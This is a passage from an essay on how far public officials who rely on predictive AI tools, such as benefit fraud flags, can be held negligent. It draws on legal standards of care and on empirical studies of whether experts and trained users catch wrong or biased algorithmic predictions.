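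A supervisor can also have the formal power to intervene but not be paying enough attention to use it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly, while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Harvard's JOLT Digest notes that prosecutors charged the driver, whereas the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. People find it difficult to stay alert while watching a largely reliable system, so there is reason to examine how the company set up the job. But the driver still had some control, because the driver could have chosen to watch the road.

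Silva Urdaneta adds two limits on how far control determines liability. First, poor oversight creates liability only if it caused the harm, though courts can sometimes compensate for a lost chance. If proper checking would have given the claimant a 41% chance of avoiding a €1,000 loss, a court that accepted this approach could award €410, whereas a court applying the ordinary English test would normally award nothing. Second, the public body or supplier does not automatically become liable because the official lacked control. The claimant must still identify who controlled the conditions that mattered. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may help a court decide how much care those parties owed, but breaching them does not by itself establish civil liability.

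The test could reward ignorance, because an official without functional understanding lacks one of the four conditions, so their incompetence may reduce their fault. German law avoids this by asking what the office requires. Silva Urdaneta could reply that the public body is the more obvious party to blame, because it controlled the training and chose who would do the job. That reply works if the body offered no training, but it is less convincing if the official skipped a course that would have taught them how to read the score.

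## How well must a careful user understand the tool?

An official is negligent if they fall below the standard of care, which is the care and skill that a competent person doing the same job would show. Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, so it is hard to say how much that person would know about a risk score. The closest guidance comes from rules for professionals, doctors and company directors, who often rely on tools or advice they could not have produced themselves.

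### Reasonable care and customary care

English courts normally ask what a reasonable person would have done. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) lists the main considerations: the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the burden of taking precautions and the usefulness of the activity. American lawyers sometimes express the core of this as B < PL, meaning that skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the loss (L). English judges do not apply the formula, but they do weigh these three factors.

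In the worked example, the tool flagged 650 claims, of which 490 were honest. If, as before, a competent official who read the files would clear 400 of the honest claimants, reading would prevent a wrongful refusal in about 62% of flagged cases. If a wrongful refusal costs the claimant £200 and reading a file takes £10 of staff time, an official who refuses without reading saves £10 and causes an expected loss of £123. A data scientist's report on every flagged claim would be much harder to justify. Even if the reports led officials to clear all 90 remaining honest claimants, they would prevent an average loss of only about £28 per flagged claim, and each report might cost £500.

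The standard stays the same for inexperienced users but can be higher for someone who knows more than usual. Berz notes that courts take a defendant's extra knowledge into account, so a former statistician who recognises a faulty score could not argue that an ordinary caseworker would have missed it.

Courts give more weight to customary practice in skilled occupations. In *Bolam* (1957), a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he suffered severe injuries. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The hospital won because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice.

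In *Bolitho* (1997), which concerned a hospital's failure to intubate a child who died, the House of Lords confirmed that this body of opinion must have a logical basis. The hospital won that case too. But a later court held a family doctor negligent for not sending a patient with a head injury back to hospital. The judge found no logical defence for taking even a small risk of a complication that could do such grave harm.

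American law has a similar division. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that a jury in a professional malpractice case may consider only whether the defendant departed from customary practice, not whether that practice was reasonable. Choi would limit this treatment to occupations that serve a vital social function, carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and depend on subjective judgement because their field is an inexact art.

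A child-protection social worker probably meets all three of Choi's conditions. A benefits officer who compares an income with a threshold exercises little subjective judgement, although deciding whether a claimant is lying takes more. English courts can apply *Bolam* to someone who does not belong to a regulated profession. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords applied it to a council's educational psychologist who had failed to identify a pupil's dyslexia, although no statute then regulated educational psychologists.

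A customary standard works badly for many officials, though, because their employer sets the custom. Doctors from one hospital can give evidence about practice at another, but only DWP decides requests for Universal Credit advances. If everybody in an office believed that a flag meant an 80% chance of fraud, they would all meet a purely customary standard, but they would fail the test in *Bolitho* because the belief is an arithmetical mistake. Ordinary reasonable care is therefore the better test for officials outside the established professions, and office practice can be evidence of what is workable.

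It is less obvious that a reasonable official should notice the mistake unaided, because doctors make it too. Berz gives the example of a woman who has a mammogram and belongs to a group in which 1% have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. A positive result therefore means she has about a 9% chance of cancer, but a doctor may tell her it is 90%. A court might hesitate to call an official careless for failing to do a calculation that doctors can get wrong too. It would have less reason to hesitate if the department had told the official that only a quarter of flags are right.

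### What the Taskforce counts as careless use

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these principles to AI in its statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). The statement concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. It covers only private law, so it does not settle what a court should require in judicial review.

The statement is not binding either. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the Taskforce disclaims giving legal advice, but the firm expects the document to influence judges. That seems likely, since the Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of England's most senior judges and two other judges are members, according to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. English judges have also adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to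 Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view, in paragraph 62 of its statement, that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A court would hear expert evidence about what a reasonable professional doing the task should have done, and would consider any regulatory guidelines.

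How well an official must understand a predictive tool depends heavily on the task. A probation officer who starts from a percentage needs to know what it measures, but the DWP employee who never sees a score does not. The situation matters too, because mistakenly requesting one more document does far less harm than mistakenly leaving a child with a violent parent.

Breach can take several forms. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, sets out the ones that the Taskforce identified for lawyers:

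- **Due diligence.** The lawyer did not investigate the system properly before using it for clients.
- **Understanding.** The lawyer did not know enough about the system, and could not explain how it would help the client.
- **Transparency.** The lawyer did not tell the client about the use of AI.
- **Confidentiality.** The lawyer put confidential information into an insecure system.
- **Testing.** Nobody checked sufficiently that the system suited the task.
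- **Oversight.** The lawyer passed on an output without reviewing it, or did not deal with the risk of errors and bias.

A solicitor who buys a tool and uses it alone could commit all six. In a benefits office, responsibility for them would usually be divided. The department chose the tool and had the means to test it, so a failure of due diligence or testing would normally be the department's. The deciding official is more exposed to liability for poor understanding or oversight. According to Clyde & Co's summary, a professional who does not understand a tool well enough will find it harder to argue that they used it with reasonable care. The firm recommends that healthcare providers train users before introducing a tool, and the same advice would suit a benefits authority.

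The Taskforce leaves open how well users must understand an AI tool. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*, which discusses the earlier draft, notes that reasonable skill can change as technology and practice develop. An official who knew enough about a tool in 2024 may not know enough after the department has retrained it.

### The lawyer's rule: understanding without expertise

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, covers lawyers who use generative AI, which produces text and other content. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they use, but they don't have to become AI experts. They must keep this understanding up to date, and can either acquire it themselves or draw on the expertise of others.

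The opinion is advisory and interprets model rules of professional conduct. Breaking such a rule does not in itself entitle a client to damages, although a court may treat the breach as evidence of negligence. The opinion could still help a court decide what competence with a new tool involves, because lawyers, like officials, are answerable for work they do with a machine's help.

How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion describes a lawyer who wants AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read every contract in full.

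Officials could use a similar method without anyone on the team needing to read code. Suppose a team manager picks 50 past flags at random, has experienced staff investigate each one thoroughly, and counts the frauds. If 25% of all the tool's flags are frauds, the share in the sample will usually fall between about 13% and 37%. That is far too imprecise to show whether the tool has become slightly worse since last year, but it is enough to show that 80% would be a serious overestimate.

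The comparison with lawyers does not extend to checking a single output. *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026) recounts guidance that judges in England and Wales must check the accuracy of information from an AI tool before relying on it. A lawyer can look up whether a case cited by a chatbot exists. An official cannot check a 25% chance of fraud in the same way, because the claim will turn out to be either fraudulent or honest, and either result is compatible with the prediction. The official can check the facts that went into the score and investigate the claimant's circumstances, but needs the results of many cases to tell whether the 25% is right.

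Checking also takes time. Vos predicts that a judge with 1,000 decisions to make will approve the machine's recommendations because of economic and time pressures. Judges have more training and independence than most benefits officers, so officers are unlikely to resist the same pressures. A standard that depends on the situation may make some allowance for a heavy caseload, but a claimant could then argue that the employer was careless to assign so many cases.

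### What doctors need before and after the prediction

Opinion 512 does not specify which facts a reasonable understanding includes. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, is more specific about clinicians and divides the information they need into two stages.

Berz calls the first stage pre-deployment transparency. Before adopting a tool, clinicians should be able to learn its intended scope, where its data came from and the limits of its performance. They cannot reasonably be expected to assess its technical architecture or statistical validity themselves, so Berz would have them rely on an institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the health service. A doctor who followed an AI system that NICE had recommended would normally be acting reasonably, unless the tool's instructions or the patient's condition gave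 a reason for doubt.

The second stage, post-deployment interpretability, concerns each output. The clinician should be able to understand, in medical terms, why the tool made its recommendation, so a display of only "malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough. Berz suggests also showing the patient features that raised the estimate (such as the size and growth of a lesion), the uncertainty of the estimate, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. If doctors cannot question the tool in this way, Berz argues, the law cannot readily require them to follow it.

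Following a prediction without understanding it can be negligent too. Berz imagines a doctor who orders no further tests after a tool fails to flag a brain tumour. If a mistake would be grave and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. But if a physical examination, scan or laboratory test independently confirms the tool's conclusion, relying on it can be reasonable even though nobody can explain the output.

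The same should hold for black-box fraud scores. A benefits officer who obtains proof that a claimant invented a tenancy would have good grounds to refuse the claim even without a score.

The first stage fits public administration less well. No body equivalent to NICE assesses fraud tools in Britain, and the DWP vouches for a model that it built and uses itself. An official can reasonably assume that colleagues have tested a tool, but this gives less assurance than an independent evaluation, and the assumption stops being reasonable once the official learns of a defect. Berz writes that a doctor may be negligent in relying on a tool that nobody has validated for the patient's group. An official who knows that flags on older claimants are less often correct, and still treats them like any other flag, is in a worse position than that doctor because the weakness is known.

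A reasonable objection to the second stage is that explanations can overload readers, as Berz accepts, and that a list of features can make a weak prediction look well founded. An official who sees that a recent change of address raised the score may count that fact twice. Telling a benefits officer that one flag in four is right may be more useful than explaining one score in detail. Berz's test is more convincing for medical images, where a doctor can judge whether the highlighted area contains a tumour.

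### Directors and the plausibility check

Company directors regularly approve plans based on legal or financial advice they are not qualified to give. The German *ISION* case, which the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2011, shows when they can rely on such advice. Langenbucher's *Ownership and Trust* (2025) recounts how an executive board increased its company's capital using a strategy that the courts later found illegal. A member of the supervisory board had suggested the strategy, and his law firm had worked on it. The directors argued that they had trusted the lawyers in good faith.

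The court rejected that defence. Directors are responsible for finding out what the law requires, even if none of them is a lawyer. They can escape liability by relying on advice, but only under certain conditions. Taylor Wessing (2021), a law firm, lists them:

- the adviser is independent and qualified to answer the question
- the directors give the adviser a full account of the facts and the necessary documents
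- the directors carefully check whether the advice is plausible
- the advice is in writing

The Institute for Law and Finance's *Reliance on Experts vs Reliance on AI* notes that the plausibility check German directors make on expert advice does not require an independent assessment, whereas Australian law does. Langenbucher describes the German check as comparing the advice with the directors' own market knowledge and experience. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, directors who rely on an outside expert must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

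An official could apply the German conditions to a fraud tool by treating the people who tested it as the expert. A salesperson for the supplier would not be independent, but the department's own data scientists might be, since Mondaq's *Increased liability for board members* reports that a Munich court accepted a company's in-house legal department as generally suitable to advise its directors. The official would then consider what information the tool lacked, such as a letter that arrived after the tool produced its score, and compare the score with the file. A short written summary of the tests would satisfy the last condition.

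The comparison has limits, because directors can question a lawyer but not a score. Langenbucher notes that neither German nor Delaware law has separate rules for directors who use technical tools, from pocket calculators to powerful computers. Langenbucher adds that directors can often treat a prediction as one more uncertain assumption. For example, a drug company's board may invest in research based on an AI system's predictions about proteins. The board needs to know how reliable the predictions are and what it would cost to test them, but not how the system produced them.

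Courts tolerate this because directors have wide discretion to take business risks with the company's money, but they allow less discretion over legal compliance. In Langenbucher's example, a bank assesses borrowers with a black-box model that ignores sex and ethnicity but may pick up the same information from first names. The bank's directors cannot necessarily dismiss this as a business risk, because the law forbids discrimination in lending. Langenbucher argues that courts scrutinise a decision most strictly when it leaves little discretion and depends heavily on outside help. A refusal of benefit based mainly on a score fits that description closely, because a claimant who meets the conditions is legally entitled to the benefit.

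The Chief Justice of New South Wales, Andrew Bell, has observed that a company director who adopts an AI recommendation without independent reasoning has not made a "conscious decision", according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI governance*. The director then loses the protection that the law gives to honest business judgements. But the law firm Maddocks describes a 2026 judgment in which Justice Lee accepted and even encouraged boards' use of AI as an aid.

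### What the fraud-flag official should know

None of these rules was written for benefits officers, so a court could apply them only by analogy. If it did, it would expect roughly the following of the official with the fraud flag.

| Standard | Purpose | Error rates | Excluded facts | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce statement | Which task the tool suits | Where errors and bias are likely | The limits of the output | When the official does not understand an output well enough to review it |
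| Opinion 512 | What this particular tool can do | Enough to decide how much to check | What this tool cannot take into account | When the official needs somebody else's expertise |
| Berz's test | The tool's intended scope | Tested performance, including for this claimant's group | What drove this score, and whether the case is unusual | When the reasons are missing or conflict with the file |
| *ISION* rule | Which question the testers answered | Whether their results are plausible | What information the tool lacked | When the result conflicts with the official's experience |

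The four standards differ most over how well the official must understand an individual score. Berz would want the official to understand the reasons for it. Under the *ISION* rule, the official could accept a score without reasons if competent people had tested the tool and the result was plausible given the file. The *ISION* rule is probably enough for a fraud flag that only starts an investigation. The case for Berz's standard grows stronger the more heavily the official relies on the score to refuse payment.

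An official could learn most of this from a page of guidance: the tool flags claims that resemble past frauds, about one flag in four is right, flags are less reliable for some groups, and the tool's predictions do not use documents submitted after the claim.

The guidance could also give a rough rule for when to escalate a concern. If a quarter of flags are right, an official who investigates ten flagged claims has about a 6% chance of finding no fraud, so ten honest claimants in a row should not cause much concern. The chance of twenty in a row is about 0.3%, so a run that long is worth reporting, although it will sometimes happen by luck in a department with hundreds of officials.

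None of the four standards requires the deciding official to read or write code, build a model, or measure its error rates across the population. The official who took a flag to mean an 80% chance of fraud would fail all four for not knowing one number and what it means.

Written reasons matter in negligence claims as well as in judicial review. Mandagere reports that courts may treat a claimant's evidence more generously if a professional should have recorded a decision about an output's reliability but did not. The principle comes from *Keefe* (2010), where the court viewed an employee's evidence of harmful noise favourably because the employer had failed to measure noise levels on its ships. But in a 2012 medical case that Berz discusses, the judge refused to draw an inference in the claimant's favour from a missing call log, because there was no duty to keep it.

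Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they entered, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A two-sentence record might be enough for a fraud flag.

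## Does knowing the field help an official catch wrong predictions?

Under the standards of care described above, an official should notice when a prediction conflicts with the file. This takes domain expertise more than knowledge of the tool, but the evidence on how well people who know their field do it is mixed. Child-protection workers in two American counties corrected a faulty risk score or made good use of a sound one, but most judges in one large American city made worse bail decisions when they overrode an algorithm.

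Expertise improves accuracy only if the official clears honest claimants at a higher rate than fraudulent ones. A high rate of overrides does not show that skill. In the worked example, 490 of the 650 flagged claimants were honest. An official who decided each case by tossing a coin would clear about 245 honest people and 80 fraudsters. About three in four of those cleared would be honest, the same share as among everyone flagged. Many experiments measure only how often people follow a tool, which is little evidence of whether they can tell honest claimants from fraudulent ones.

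### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which evidence to trust.

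The researchers looked for automation bias by testing whether people followed the algorithm more often than they followed human experts who gave the same score.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

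None of the experiments found automation bias. The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance, and the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

This is less reassuring than it looks because participants saw the conflicting evaluation right beside the score, whereas an official with a full caseload may have to look for it. The task also had no correct answer because the teachers were fictional, and if the scores really were 95% accurate, the participants who ignored them may have made the worse choice. The third experiment did not strictly test domain expertise either. Its civil servants worked for bodies such as ministries, municipalities, water boards and the police, and most of them probably knew little about assessing teachers.

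The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

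This is weak evidence of selective adherence. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.042, against 0.083 on the usual two-sided test). Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group, though the sample was too small to show whether the two groups really differed. The civil servants, by contrast, followed the low score less often when the teacher had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch name (8.3%).

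Other research has found selective adherence among both laypeople and professionals. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Green and Chen (2019) in which laypeople read about people who had been arrested and predicted whether they would reoffend. Participants followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Legal training evidently did not prevent a similar pattern among judges in Kentucky. A 2018 study of court records there found that judges were more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

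### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applications for childcare benefit, with nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask the applicants for more information. They wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some of the families went bankrupt or broke up. Parliament published a report on the scandal in December 2020, titled "Unprecedented Injustice".

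The employees who checked the applications worked with benefits every day and could look beyond the algorithm's flag, but this did not protect the families. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory. An expert is unlikely to catch a mistake that their own office also makes. The tax authority also applied the law so strictly that a small error could cost a family its whole allowance, so an employee who knew the office's rules perfectly could still ruin an honest family.

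Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal changed how civil servants responded to their experiment. A third of the participants named it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants' score, a difference that could be due to chance. Distrust of algorithms therefore seems to have come mainly from people who had heard about their use in government. On this reading, the scandal also made officials more careful about ethnic discrimination.

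The researchers consider two other explanations. Professional training may have helped the civil servants to overcome prejudice, but other studies have found discrimination by highly trained officials. Or the civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly since a panel linked to the government had invited them. The scandal is a plausible explanation, but nobody ran the same experiment on civil servants before it happened, so there is no baseline. Even if the scandal does explain the result, it made the civil servants warier of algorithms in general, and an official who distrusts every score will reject good predictions along with bad ones.

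### Child-protection workers who knew more than the tool

Some of the best evidence that experts can catch errors comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that scored each reported family from 1 to 20. The workers used the score, the phone call and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. The fault caused the tool to receive zeros in place of some of the information, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

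The workers often noticed when a score was too low. Of the families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those who should have scored higher, but to only about 30% of the rest. The investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited. This suggests that the workers had spotted real problems.

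Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. Workers investigated 66% of marked families and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were therefore responding to something other than the score, but they still investigated most of the families marked by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of these investigations.

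Experts may look hardest for the mistakes they most want to avoid, which for a hotline worker probably means missing a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. By contrast, these judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

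The hotline workers had two advantages. They could still see the correct information in the county's records, and they had learned to interpret those records before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether people who started the job later would do as well. The fault was also relatively easy to catch, because the records contradicted what the tool had received. If the tool had received the right information but given too much weight to some of it, the workers would have found no contradiction.

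A more recent study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), followed 4,681 children in a Colorado county whose families had been reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers, drawn from a pool of about 170, had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the chance that the authorities would take the child into foster care within two years. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection.

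Children did better when the team had access to the score. Hospital admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that result was significant (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% on this index fell by 60%.

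The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. The score did not take into account the latest allegation, which the team had just heard. A child with no history might get a low score even though the caller had clearly described sexual abuse and state law required an investigation. Another might score 20 because of old reports even though the new one described nothing that legally counted as abuse or neglect. The teams' notes suggest that the score prompted them to discuss what had changed in the family.

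The score may also have corrected a bias in the workers' judgement. They investigated low-scoring black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they worked without the score, but at similar rates when they had it. The trial included only 170 black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Experienced workers made the decisions in both arms of the trial, so it does not show how novices would have done. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so the trial did not test that either. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this comparison is based on modelling, not random assignment.

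### Judges who overrode bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that most judges in one American city predicted less accurately than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The data covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges had to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

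A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. But defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random, so the researchers could fill in the missing figures using results from judges who released nearly everybody with similar scores.

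On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people for every 1,000 released. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting bail, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent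 offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. Both facts make it less likely that the judges were pursuing other aims. The same comparison would be unfair to the Colorado workers, who also had to consider whether an investigation would help the child. An official who departs from a score because the law requires them to consider other factors has not necessarily made a worse prediction.

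Outside pressure does not seem to make judges better at choosing when to override algorithmic recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that shortly before re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed one is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends. Personal liability could have a similar effect on officials.

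### Professionals with nothing to add

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI. The study was for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were not public officials, but the AI Act treats many hiring and credit tools as high-risk, as it does benefits tools.

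Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Those in human resources tried to pick people who would do well at adding numbers, and the bankers tried to pick people who would return more of a loan. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see when being a woman had lowered it.

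The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI did not, while those who used the discriminatory AI discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality still affected their choices, whichever AI they used.

They often rejected the AI's advice, though. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the same team's conference paper, reports that participants picked the AI's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The AI's bias still had some influence on their choices.

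Catching an inaccurate prediction and catching a discriminatory one can therefore be different tasks. In the researchers' checks, the generic AI was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, though they had no separate data to test either on. A professional who cared only about accuracy would have had some reason to prefer the generic AI, even though it was discriminatory. In interviews with 13 participants, professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

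Domain expertise had little chance to help in the experiment. Knowing how to recruit staff doesn't help much in predicting who can add four numbers quickly, and the professionals saw only the six characteristics the generic AI had, with no conversations or documents to draw on. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar limit, in which the qualified candidates had equal credentials. When the file gives no reason to prefer one candidate, even a biased suggestion can determine who is chosen.

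### When expertise adds accuracy

Experts improved on a prediction mainly when they had relevant facts that the tool lacked. The Allegheny workers had correct records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. Angelova and colleagues cite research with a similar finding, that AI predictions did not make radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. But the weaker judges had the same kind of reports as the better ones and used them badly, so an expert also has to know which facts matter.

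People usually learn to catch wrong predictions from feedback, which officials often do not get. A judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have come back to court. A benefits officer who refuses an honest claimant may hear nothing more unless the claimant appeals, and DWP would count the refusal as a correct flag. Years of experience can then strengthen a habit without testing it. One shocking case is also feedback, but it led the weaker judges to detain low-risk people. Better feedback would cover many cases, including some that the official decided the other way. DWP's random referrals could help if somebody told employees how those cases turned out.

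De-Arteaga and colleagues note earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on automated advice. The Colorado workers had only minutes for each family and still did well, probably because the score summarised a long history and left them more time to discuss the new report. An office that used the score to double each official's caseload would lose this benefit.

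Whether an expert should override the tool also depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose an official's judgement is right in 80% of cases and the tool is right in 70%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree about 38 times, and the official will be right in 24 of them. If a new version of the tool is right in 90% of cases, they will disagree about 26 times, and the same official will be right in only eight. Overriding the tool on general judgement alone would then cause more errors than it corrected. A specific fact that the tool lacks, such as a landlord's confirmation of a tenancy, can still justify an override.

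None of these studies directly compared experts with novices using the same tool and files, so they don't show how much expertise improves accuracy. They do show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, although most participants in the experiment would have earned more by following the AI.

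A court or manager should therefore be cautious about treating long service as proof that an official can supervise a tool. The official's reasons for overriding the tool would be more informative. If an official says "The tool did not have the landlord's letter", somebody else can check that. An official who says "I have seen hundreds of these claims" offers nothing to check unless they also know how those claims turned out.

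## Does learning about AI make an official a better overseer?

Most of the laws on AI oversight call for AI competence, and the obvious way to provide it is training. In trials, teaching people about AI often changes how readily they follow a tool, but it does not reliably help them follow the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The evidence comes from students, doctors, military cadets and the general public, and none of the experiments below tested civilian officials on real cases.

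### Why an override rate proves nothing

Suppose a benefits office tests an official on 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. A tool recommends paying or refusing each claim and is wrong in 40 of them. The official overrides 24 of the 40 wrong recommendations (60%), but also 32 of the 160 right ones (20%). That corrects 24 errors and adds 32, so the official's final decisions contain 48 errors, compared with 40 for the tool alone.

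The official overrode 56 predictions, or 28%, but officials with the same override rate can get very different results.

| | Wrong predictions overridden (of 40) | Right predictions overridden (of 160) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40 |
| Official in the example | 24 | 32 | 28% | 48 |
| Official who overrides at random | about 11 | about 45 | 28% | about 74 |
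| More skilled official | 36 | 20 | 28% | 24 |

When there are only two possible outcomes, overriding predictions reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Here the right predictions outnumbered the wrong ones by four to one, so the official had to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one, but was only three times as likely.

The kind of error matters too. If the 24 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 32 new ones were payments to people who did not qualify, the office might reasonably prefer the official's 48 errors to the tool's 40.

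Researchers therefore measure two rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance as failing to switch when it is right. It counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. To use these measures, an office would have to record the official's own view before showing the prediction. Otherwise it could not tell whether the tool misled the official or the official would have made the same mistake alone.

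*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why both rates are needed. Its participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. With one version of the interface, people followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The second group was more willing to follow the AI but not detectably better at telling good advice from bad.

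### People who already know about AI

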